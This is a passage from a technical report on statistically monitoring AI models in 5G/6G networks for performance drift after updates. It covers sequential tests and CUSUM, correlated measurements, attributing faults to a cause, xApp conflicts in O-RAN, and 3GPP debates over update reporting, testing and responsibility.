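Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that anyone who checks a stable model daily at this level for a year will almost certainly see false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the effect in a different field, where one language model grades the output of another. Li repeated a 5% test on a rolling window each time a new grade arrived, and the test raised an alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. In 60 runs that contained a change, 16 alarms came before the change.

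### A test that stays valid at every look

A sequential test keeps a running measure of the evidence against a model and raises an alarm when it reaches a fixed limit. Suppose a beam predictor must succeed in at least 90% of cases, and the tester wants to detect a fall to 87%. Each observation contributes a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome at 87% divided by its probability at 90%:

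- correct prediction: 0.87 / 0.90 ≈ 0.967
- wrong prediction: 0.13 / 0.10 = 1.3

The evidence starts at 1, and the tester multiplies it by the ratio for each new observation. If the true success rate is exactly 90%, the average ratio is 0.87 + 0.13 = 1, as in a fair bet. A gambler who starts with one coin and plays only fair games, without borrowing, has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100 coins. Ville's inequality gives the general rule for a sound model:

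probability that the evidence ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

For α = 0.01, the tester raises the alarm when the ratio reaches 100. The 1% limit on false alarms covers the whole test, so the tester can check the ratio after every observation. The limit also holds if the model is better than 90%, because the average ratio is then below 1.

Logarithms show how long detection takes. If true success has fallen to 87%, the natural logarithm of the evidence grows on average by

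0.87 × ln(0.87/0.90) + 0.13 × ln(0.13/0.10) ≈ 0.0046 per observation

It has to reach ln(100) ≈ 4.6, so the alarm takes roughly 4.6 / 0.0046 = 1,000 observations. This number varies widely by chance, and about one alarm in ten would take more than 1,900. If success falls to 80% and the tester designed the ratios for that rate, the growth is 0.044 per observation and the alarm takes roughly 100 observations.

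The tester does not know in advance how bad an update will be, and a poor guess can be costly:

| True success rate | Test designed for 87% | Test designed for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | About 1,000 observations | Usually no alarm |
| 85% | About 440 | About 1,200 |
| 80% | About 180 | About 100 |

A simple solution is to run both tests and average their evidence. The average reaches 100 by the time either test reaches 200, which takes about 1,150 observations at 87% and 120 at 80%. Averaging slows the tester only slightly in either case and keeps the 1% guarantee.

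At the earlier rate of one useful comparison every ten seconds, one phone would need nearly three hours of active use for 1,000 comparisons and about 17 minutes for 100. Pooling phones with the same model version is much faster. It also avoids running a million separate tests, which could raise up to 10,000 false alarms at α = 0.01. With a separate test for each phone, a limit of 100 million would keep the chance of any false alarm among a million phones at 1%, but detecting a fall to 87% would then take about 4,000 observations per phone.

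Pooling can hide a fault in one group, as when success in vehicles fell to 80% but the overall rate stayed above 90%. A test of the 90% floor would rarely raise an alarm, however long it ran. A separate test of the 85% floor for vehicles, with its limit doubled to 200 because there are now two tests, would need about 590 vehicle observations. If a tenth of all observations come from vehicles, that means about 5,900 in total. Li found the same effect in an experiment where quality fell slightly on a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the fall, even with reliable grades for 30% of items, but one that tracked topics separately did.

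### Faults that begin at an unknown time

After an update, the tester can also use the Korea Testing Laboratory's "effective-from" message to start the evidence at 1 when the new version takes effect. No such message marks the start of drift. While a model still succeeds 90% of the time, the logarithm of the evidence falls by about 0.0043 per observation, reaching about −43 after 10,000 observations. If the success rate then drops to 87%, the evidence needs about 10,000 more observations to reach the alarm threshold.

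CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ln(likelihood ratio of observation *t*))

The test raises an alarm when *S* reaches a chosen limit. With a limit of 4.6, this happens about 800 observations after the success rate drops to 87%, however long the model worked well beforehand. But the tester loses the lifetime guarantee. Because *S* starts over each time it returns to zero, even a sound model will eventually trigger an alarm, on average after somewhat more than 20,000 observations at this limit. Raising the limit to about 8.3 extends that average to roughly a million observations and only doubles the detection delay, to about 1,600.

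Farran's PITMonitor keeps the lifetime guarantee without knowing when a fault begins. It calculates the evidence for every possible starting time τ and adds the results, weighting each by 1/(τ(τ + 1)). The weights add up to 1 but become very small for late starts. If a method with these weights tested the 90% floor, detecting a fault that began after 10,000 observations might require evidence of about 10 billion, which could take up to 5,000 observations at 87% success. CUSUM therefore suits drift better in a system that runs for years, if operators can tolerate an occasional false alarm.

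Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial data streams for each of three types of change, with 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after it. A neural network predicted a number and its uncertainty, and PITMonitor checked whether the network's calibration had changed, meaning how well its predicted probabilities matched the outcomes. PITMonitor detected changes about as often as the best of seven existing detectors, all at their default settings, but took much longer when the change affected only some inputs. Because it detects only changes, it would also miss a model that had been badly calibrated from the start, and a conformance claim needs a fixed minimum standard. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) each describe a method that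 comes closer to this, by testing whether a deployed model's losses have become excessive while controlling the rate of false alarms.

### What correlated measurements do to the delay

The figure of 1,000 observations assumes that each one provides independent evidence, but radio measurements often do not. For example, a channel model that 3GPP was considering in May 2026 for a 6G study gives nearby locations similar line-of-sight conditions and shadow fading, the loss of signal behind obstacles. A phone behind a building can therefore make one wrong prediction after another for the same reason.

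Eighteen wrong predictions in a row multiply the evidence by 1.3¹⁸, or about 112, which is enough to raise an alarm. A phone that took full measurements every 160 milliseconds would collect them in less than three seconds in one bad spot. The test would count them as 18 separate pieces of evidence, although they might amount to only one. Ville's inequality still applies if the chance of a wrong prediction never exceeds 10%, whatever the earlier results. A sound model that averages 90% accuracy over a whole city does not meet this condition when the phone has just entered a difficult street.

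The usual remedy is to use fewer observations, spaced far enough apart to be nearly independent, but this lengthens the delay. Suppose conditions stay similar over about 50 metres. A phone carried at a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second then provides one such observation every 36 seconds, so collecting 1,000 takes about ten hours instead of three. A stationary phone provides almost none. Combining phones in different places helps, but phones in the same cell share its traffic and interference.

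Measurement errors can also invalidate the guarantee. If 2% of correct predictions are recorded as wrong, a model with a true rate of 90% appears to succeed only 88.2% of the time. The test designed for 87% would then raise a false alarm after about 4,400 observations on average. The tester can correct for this by lowering the floor in the calculation, but must know the error rate to do so.

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) shows how badly a guarantee can fail on real data. The researchers replayed streams of forecasts through detectors of this general type, which raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The automatic response to these alarms did more harm than good. Before relying on a guarantee, the researchers recommend counting alarms on clean data and checking how strongly observations depend on each other. For a beam predictor, a manufacturer could run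 the planned test on months of records from a version known to be sound. If alarms were much more common than the formula allows, the manufacturer would have to space the observations further apart or raise the limit.

### Which cause moved the measurement

A correct alarm shows only that performance has fallen, and the cause may lie outside the updated model. 3GPP's *Status Report to TSG* (draft, March 2025) records this as an open issue in RAN4, which wanted to know whether monitoring can "unambiguously identify individual model performance with reasonable complexity". RAN4 noted that the channel, interference, scheduling (how the base station shares out capacity) and other AI models also affect the measurements. It had not concluded that monitoring could not isolate one model's performance, but it wanted an answer before choosing between monitoring and tests before activation.

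Companies disagreed about this a month later. According to the moderator in 3GPP's *Topic summary for [114bis][127] NR_AIML_air_part2* (2025), Nokia's position was that monitoring cannot and should not identify problems in a particular phone's model. vivo argued that, for two-sided models, monitoring can distinguish between a cause in the phone, a cause in the network and drift. CATT considered the search for causes to be outside RAN4's performance testing. Apple proposed first determining whether the model or something external caused the performance loss, then looking for the specific fault in the model.

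Nokia's view is reasonable if the network only has to decide whether to switch a function off, because users benefit from fallback whatever the cause. A manufacturer needs to know more about the cause before withdrawing an update from a million phones, and so does an auditor before changing a certificate.

Running a conventional method in parallel helps with Apple's first stage, as in VERITAS. For channel prediction, the phone's latest measurement can serve as this reference. If only the prediction's similarity score falls after an update, the update is the likely cause, but if the measurement's score falls too, users may be moving faster. However, faster movement makes a measurement outdated sooner and may affect a good predictor less, so a constant gap between the scores does not prove that the model is sound.

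Fixed test cases give a clearer answer. Li's monitor regularly gave the grading model the same set of old items, which people had already scored. Because the items never changed, any shift in their grades had to come from the grading model, not the product. This method identified the cause correctly in all 60 runs after a real version change and in 110 of 120 runs after a change to stricter grading instructions. Page–Hinkley, a detector closely related to CUSUM, stayed within its permitted false-alarm rate on the same data but found only 8% of the version changes.

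A phone could do something similar by regularly running its beam predictor on stored measurements. If the score on these stayed the same while performance in the field fell, the conditions would probably have changed rather than the model. Apple similarly suggests adding known values to the data that a two-sided compressor processes, so that the base station can check whether they come out correctly. Both methods require the developer not to train on the reference data, and neither can detect a fault that appears only under new conditions.

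### Random alternation between old and new models

When two versions cannot use the same input at the same time, an operator can switch between them at random. In channel compression, for example, a phone normally sends one report at a time. A random draw could decide whether the old or the new encoder produces each report, and the base station would use the matching decoder. If the two versions are equally good, each failure is equally likely to come from either one, regardless of traffic or weather.

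*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses a related idea for models that predict loan defaults. Its monitor takes the number of defaults in a month as given and checks which loans defaulted, so a general rise in defaults does not trigger an alarm. In a network, the tester would take the number of failed reports in an hour as given and count how many came from the new encoder.

Suppose the old encoder fails in 10% of reports and the new one in 13%. On average, 13 of every 23 failures come from the new encoder. The tester multiplies the evidence by (13/23) / (1/2) ≈ 1.13 for a failure of the new encoder and by (10/23) / (1/2) ≈ 0.87 for a failure of the old one. The logarithm of the evidence grows by about 0.0085 per failure on average, so the evidence takes about 540 failures, or 4,700 reports, to reach 100. That is more than four times as many observations as the test against a fixed floor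 needs.

In return, the false-alarm guarantee no longer requires independent radio conditions. Even if the phone spends ten minutes in a bad spot, chance decides which encoder handles each report there. But the method assumes that one report does not affect whether the next succeeds. It compares the new version only with the old one, so the tester still needs a fixed floor to keep small losses from adding up over many updates.

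A controller that adjusts cells cannot switch versions every few milliseconds, because its actions have lasting effects. An operator could instead randomly assign a version to each group of cells for a day at a time. This would balance out differences between weekdays, districts and weather, but each group would supply only one observation a day. If the rate of dropped calls typically varies by 30% between such observations, detecting a 10% rise takes about 390 of them, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing a real rise. With 40 groups of cells, the trial would last about ten days.

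A trial can compare the old and updated models only while both are in use, so a manufacturer that updates every phone on the same night cannot make the comparison. A limited rollout provides good evidence if the manufacturer randomly chooses which phones receive the update first. If the newest phones get it first, differences in hardware may look like effects of the model.

### When AI controllers affect one another

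Random assignment can still mislead if a model affects cells running the other version. Suppose two neighbouring cells each drop 10 calls an hour. An operator gives one of them a new energy-saving controller, which pushes much of that cell's traffic onto the other. The first cell now drops 6 calls an hour and the second drops 18. The new version therefore appears to drop a third as many calls as the old one, although the total has risen from 20 to 24. Assigning versions to larger groups of cells, with unmeasured cells between the groups, reduces this error but leaves fewer groups to compare.

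Other learning systems make the problem worse. If a second controller learns during the trial, it may adapt to the new version's behaviour and keep acting on what it learned after the old version returns. Waiting after each switch helps only if the second controller forgets quickly. A conventional controller running in parallel cannot serve as a reference either, because only one controller can act on the network at a time. In NICT's example of the overloaded edge node, each system's decision was sensible on its own, so a search for a single faulty model would fail.

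*Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) describes the three types of conflict that the O-RAN ALLIANCE distinguishes for applications in network controllers. These applications are rApps, which act over periods longer than a second, and xApps, which act over periods of 10 milliseconds to a second.

- **Direct:** two applications change the same setting.
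- **Indirect:** they change different settings that depend on each other, such as transmission power and whether the radio is on.
- **Implicit:** one application's actions affect something that another controls, without an obvious link between their settings.

Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues staged conflicts between applications on a 5G testbed with five commercial phones (*Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, 2026). One application shifted capacity between three slices, which are virtual networks that share a cell. Another guaranteed 40% of the cell's capacity to one phone in each slice. The two were bound to conflict because no slice could receive more than 39% and the guarantees added up to 120%.

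Over 17 minutes and 276 control cycles, the detector recorded 147 cases in which a guarantee exceeded its slice's limit and 49 in which guarantees exceeded the cell's total capacity. It also recorded 11 cases in which a slice's share kept changing, which the researchers classed as implicit conflicts. The detector counted a continuing conflict at most once every 20 seconds, so the totals mainly reflect the length of the run. They do not indicate how often conflicts occur in commercial networks. Both applications also followed fixed rules instead of learning.

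The experiment shows more about what an operator needs to measure. The detector found the conflicts by comparing commands in a shared log, without waiting for service to degrade. Measuring the conflicts' effects was harder because the base station's counters did not show which slice a phone belonged to, and the phones' radio identifiers changed when they reconnected. Sinha and colleagues therefore estimated each slice's use from traffic in the core network. In one part of the run, slices exceeded their configured maximum 39% of the time, so the command log alone did not show what users received.

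Timing can also hide which application is responsible. Brach del Prever and colleagues explain that two applications setting the same value can make it swing back and forth if they act equally often. If one acts every 0.1 seconds and the other every 5 seconds, the faster one prevails, accounting for 98% of the combined behaviour under the paper's frequency weighting. A bad update to the slower application could therefore leave little trace in live data until someone switched off the faster one.

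Testing applications together before deployment would reveal some of these effects, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten applications form 45 pairs, and if each application can run at three timings, there are 405 cases to test. Brach del Prever and colleagues instead record each application's behaviour separately and combine the records according to how often each one acts. They tried this on Colosseum, a testbed that emulates radio conditions, with one base station and three phones in a simulated central Rome. They used two xApps, one that reduced capacity to save energy and one that increased it to raise data rates. They report that they accurately predicted the effect on performance for timings they had not tested.

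Their method assumes that neither application changes its decisions much in response to the other, which may not hold for controllers that learn. PACIFISTA, the framework it builds on, profiles an application only once, when the application enters the operator's catalogue, so a retrained application would need a new profile.

Other researchers use machine learning to search for causes. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes GRAPHICA, which represents applications and settings as a graph, predicts the type of conflict and identifies the xApps behind it. If one of those xApps learns something new, the graph may no longer describe its behaviour. According to *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (2026), O-RAN's specification for the faster controller already includes a procedure to help reduce conflicts. Operators can build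 on it, but they still need evidence of which application to change.

### Failures too rare to detect in time

A beam predictor produces so many results that even small losses become visible if enough phones take part. Emergency calls are much rarer. Suppose an update to a network controller raises the failure rate of emergency calls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. A sequential test with α = 0.01 would need about 33,000 calls to detect this. In a region with 100 emergency calls a day, that would take about eleven months, during which about three calls would fail. If the update only doubled the failure rate, the test would need about 1.2 million calls, which would take 33 years.

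Adding data from ordinary calls helps only if those calls fail for the same reasons as emergency calls. An operator could also watch for early signs, such as phones that barely keep their connection, but would have to show that these predict failed emergency calls. A period without failures provides little reassurance, as the zero-failure calculation for laboratory tests showed.

Some dangerous conditions are rare. A controller might fail only when a storm cuts power to several sites while a stadium is emptying. Months of normal operation would provide no evidence about that case, and the first sign of the problem could be a regional outage. Live data can also be missing when a fault is worst, because a phone without a connection cannot report its failure at the time. Operators should therefore count missing reports as possible failures and rely on emulation and guards for rare combinations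 of events.

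## Who reports updates, who tests and who acts on failure

Someone has to know that an updated model exists before anyone can test it, and someone has to be able to withdraw it if it performs badly. For AI functions in phones, these two roles belong to different companies. The phone's maker knows when a model changes, but the base station controls whether the function stays on.

### Why the network may not notice a new model

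A phone may hold several models for the same function, each trained for particular speeds, places or networks. Ericsson's *How we’re solving the standardization challenges of tomorrow’s AI-driven networks* describes functionality-based management, in which the network activates the function and the phone then monitors each model, picks the best one and switches between them as conditions change. The base station also monitors performance, but for the function as a whole, whichever model the phone is using.

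The phone does tell the base station whether a function is "applicable", meaning that the phone has a model suited to the current conditions. In 3GPP's general description of the 5G radio system, this works as follows:

1. The base station asks which AI functions the phone supports, and the phone lists them.
2. The base station sends the settings for a function. It can add an "associated ID", a label for conditions on the network's side that may affect the model, such as the shape of the beams.
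3. The phone checks the label, its own internal conditions and whether it has a suitable model.
4. The phone reports the function as applicable or inapplicable.

Suppose the maker replaces the phone's beam predictor for vehicles overnight. The next morning the phone goes through the same steps and gives the same answer, so the base station receives nothing that distinguishes the new model from the old one. If the base station has requested periodic reports, the phone activates the function itself as soon as it has reported the function as applicable, so the new model can start running without a network command that could have triggered a test.

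The download does not reveal the update either. 3GPP uses the term "model transfer" only for models delivered over the radio link using its own signalling. In Release 19, it has concentrated instead on delivery "over the top", in which the phone fetches the model from a server and the network carries it like any other data. Ericsson favours this method because networks would otherwise have to store and manage models for many types of phone. It also wants operators to have some control over when and how phones download models, and 3GPP has been studying signals for this purpose.

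Operators may know which training data left a phone without knowing which model was sent back. TelecomTV's *Overview of AI/ML related Work in 3GPP* lists as an aim that operators should control the transfer of standardised training data from phones and have full visibility of those data. For data in other formats, 3GPP planned to investigate "partial visibility".

### A mandatory update report

In April 2025 the Korea Testing Laboratory proposed a message called the "AI-ML-Model-Update-Report". 3GPP's *Topic summary for [114bis][127] NR_AIML_air_part2* (2025) records the laboratory's observation that existing agreements did not explicitly require phones to signal model updates. The report would be mandatory if validation after sale relied solely on the network. This condition makes sense because a network working alone needs a signal to begin validation, unlike a phone that helps to validate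 its own update.

The moderator listed the proposal without recommending a way forward. In August the laboratory narrowed its request to the "effective-from" message described earlier. 3GPP's *WF on [118][107] 6G AI* (2026), the draft conclusions from February, contains neither message.

The case for disclosure is mainly practical. Sequential tests work fastest when they pool results from phones with the same model version, which an operator can do only if it knows the version. Nokia's idea of a "test-active" state also depends on this information. According to 3GPP's *Topic summary for [116][132]NR_AIML_air_part2* (2025), Nokia suggested that the network could start the test when a phone first reports a configuration that has not been through conformance testing, "if detectable". An update report would let the network detect this. Huang and colleagues note that 5G's signalling specification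 already has initial support for model identifiers, but this does not oblige a phone to send one after every update.

Manufacturers have reasons to keep their models private. Ericsson points out that they cannot always expose the device data needed for training, and Huawei said in April 2025 that even whether a model is still available in the phone may be proprietary. An update report could avoid most of this problem by giving an arbitrary version number instead of a description. It would still reveal how often a company updates its models, and it might reach a competitor's equipment, since Samsung and Huawei sell both phones and base stations.

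Signalling load is a weaker objection if phones report new versions but not every switch between models. If a network served 10 million phones and each received one update a month, the network would receive an average of about 4 reports per second. If each phone instead reported 50 switches a day, the network would receive about 5,800 per second. The Korea Testing Laboratory's complaint about frequent signalling concerned performance monitoring, which requires far more messages than occasional update reports.

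This narrower duty also gives phone makers more freedom in design. Phones have limited storage and may download specialised models only when they need them, or stop using a model when the battery is low. If every such change triggered a check, a maker might choose one mediocre model over several good ones. It could also leave the features out, because 3GPP had marked all of Release 19's AI features for phones as optional. Reporting a version once, when it first reaches the phone, would give operators most of what they need and let the phone switch between known versions on its own.

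### In whose laboratory

Companies also disagree about who should test an update before activation. In 3GPP's summary of February 2026, ZTE wants the test done in a testing laboratory and not in the phone maker's own, while Samsung would allow either. A 3GPP draft from November 2025 originally named the phone makers' laboratories, but the moderator changed the entry to undecided after a comment from Nokia. ZTE and Samsung both make phones and supply networks, so the disagreement is not simply between phone makers and network suppliers.

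| Place of the test | Independence | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent laboratory | The tester did not train the model | The maker pays for each test | The update waits for a free test bench |
| Phone maker's laboratory | One company trains, tests and releases the model | The maker uses its own staff and equipment | Testing can start when training ends |
| Phones in use | The network can judge, but partly on the phone's reports | Operators give up radio capacity and users battery power | Depends on how quickly evidence arrives |

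An independent laboratory has less reason than the maker to overlook a failure, though it is not completely independent if the maker chooses and pays it. Its main disadvantage is delay, which does most harm when an update repairs a fault. If an outside test takes a week and an in-house test takes a day, a million phones will each run the faulty model for six extra days.

Spot checks would combine some advantages of both. The maker could test and release every update, while an independent laboratory retested one in ten, chosen at random. A maker that wrongly passed all 12 of its monthly updates would then have a 1 − 0.9¹² = 72% chance of being caught within the year. A maker that wrongly passed only one would have a 10% chance, so the penalty would have to be large enough to deter makers even at that level of risk. The smart-home certification scheme described earlier already divides testing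 between laboratories and manufacturers.

When phones are tested in use, the network may not be able to trust a score that the phone has calculated. In 3GPP's minutes from August 2025, Ericsson says that, from the network's point of view, "we are always worried about the accuracy reporting". Qualcomm thought the only workable requirement for channel prediction was to check that the reported score exceeds a threshold. On an easily predictable channel, a phone with a good model should report a high score and pass, but so would a phone that always reported 0.95. A more convincing test would add a channel on which prediction is bound to fail and check that the score falls.

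RAN4 did not decide at that meeting whether it could define an accuracy requirement. A 3GPP draft from February 2026 settles this for Release 19, which will have no accuracy metric for monitoring channel prediction. An operator that distrusts the phone's score can have the base station request measurements instead and calculate the score itself, though this requires more signalling.

vivo argued in April 2025 that monitoring avoids the cost of extra tests. It does so for the phone maker, but operators and users then bear much of the cost, through additional measurements and through poor service before an alarm. NICT lists who should pay for verifying AI control among seven questions that its white paper leaves open. A reasonable starting point would be for the company that decides to update a model to pay for checking it, since that company can also decide how often to update.

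### One failure and six parties

An invented case shows how the division of knowledge hampers the response to a failure. A chip supplier retrains the beam predictor for its modems, and a phone maker sends the new weights to half of its phones. In the same week, a base-station vendor's software update changes the shape of the beams in some cells but keeps the old associated ID. The predictor now finds the best beam this often:

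| | Cells with old beams | Cells with new beams |
|---|---|---|
| Phones with the old model | 92% | 90% |
| Phones with the new model | 91% | 75% |

Each update does little harm by itself, but the combination is bad. The operator knows which cells have new beams but not which phones have the new model. It therefore sees averages of 91.5% in the unchanged cells and 82.5% in the changed ones, and would naturally blame the base stations. With update reports, it could fill in all four entries and see that the harm comes mainly from combining the two updates.

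The other parties have different pieces of the evidence:

| Party | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | Training data and both models; field results only if others share them | Retrain the model |
| Phone maker | Versions on its phones and any results they send back, but not the beam shapes | Return phones to the old model |
| Base-station vendor | Its own software changes | Restore the old beams or assign a new ID |
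| Operator | Scores by phone and cell | Deactivate the function through the base station |
| Certifier | Original test results and changes that the maker reports | Ask for new evidence or tests |
| Regulator | Required filings and complaints | Act on breaches of the law |

The network operator can react first to a failure. 3GPP's 2025 draft defines deactivation as an act of the network. A phone that finds an active function no longer applicable informs the base station, which should then deactivate the function. Apple proposed in August 2025 that phones also report when a model's performance leaves its validated range, which would give the network an earlier warning.

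The operator can switch off beam prediction on an affected phone, but under functionality-based management it cannot order the phone back to the previous model. With prediction off, the phone measures beams conventionally until its maker acts. The maker may be slow to act because the new model performs almost as well as its predecessor in tests with the old beams.

For the same reason, the certifier may never hear of the problem. Today's schemes depend on the maker to recognise and report a relevant change, and it is unclear whether new weights count as one. In April 2025 Ericsson wanted to ask RAN5 to explain GCF's procedure and clarify whether something similar could apply to updates. RAN4 had noted in October 2024 that it still needed to clarify whether a phone should activate changed functionality that has not passed conformance testing. Without an answer, even a failed test has no definite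 consequence. ETSI's living certificate could lapse automatically, but only if its evidence included phones in cells with the new beams.

A regulator is even less likely to become involved. The failure slows connections without endangering anyone or disturbing other radio users, so it would normally fall outside the European legal duties described earlier.

Users would probably complain to the operator, because it sells them the service. The operator could turn to the phone maker or the base-station vendor, but each could show that its update worked well with the other's old version. The vendor's position would be weaker if it should have given the new beams a new associated ID. 3GPP's specifications assign technical tasks, not liability, so compensation would depend on contracts and general law. The operator may have no contract with the chip supplier.

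NICT argues that fixed agreements between companies cannot cover every situation when each company's decision logic keeps changing, and it calls for audit trails that let someone explain a decision afterwards. For the beam predictor, a useful trail would record the model version, the associated ID and the time with every score. Operators' contracts could also require a company that changes a model without reporting it to prove that the change did not cause a later failure. That would give manufacturers a reason to report updates even if 3GPP never makes reporting mandatory.

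### When the model is in the network

If the beam predictor runs in the base station, the network side has information about the model and can also act on it. In 3GPP's description, the base station monitors such a model itself and acts on the results without informing the phone. The operator can find out from its supplier which version is running in which cell, compare versions and return to an earlier one without waiting for any phone maker.

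Outside oversight is weaker, though. The same vendor may have supplied the model, the software that monitors it and the rule for switching it off. RAN4's table of post-sale checks covers only phones, so it has no base-station equivalent of the independent laboratory that ZTE demands. An operator can partly compensate by storing the phones' measurements and calculating the scores with another company's software.

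Responsibility can also be unclear within a single operator's network. NICT gives the example of a small server near a base station that runs both a network controller and AI services for users, such as video analysis. If the services overload the processors, the controller reacts late and calls suffer, although its decisions may be correct. The cause could be the controller, competition for computing power or extra work sent from a cloud provider, and whoever runs the network control, the service or the server could be responsible. NICT suggests recording when each decision is made separately from when it is carried out, which would at least distinguish a bad decision from one carried out late.

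Phone makers also have a reason to want information from the network. For 6G, RAN4's February 2026 draft gives priority to studying AI in the base station that corrects distortion from the phone's power amplifier, and leaves the phone-side version for later. The base station could then tell a phone to transmit closer to its amplifier's limit and use the model to correct the extra distortion. If a model trained online got worse while learning, uploads would slow down even though the phone was following its instructions. Unless the base station reported the change, the phone's maker might spend weeks looking for a fault in the amplifier.
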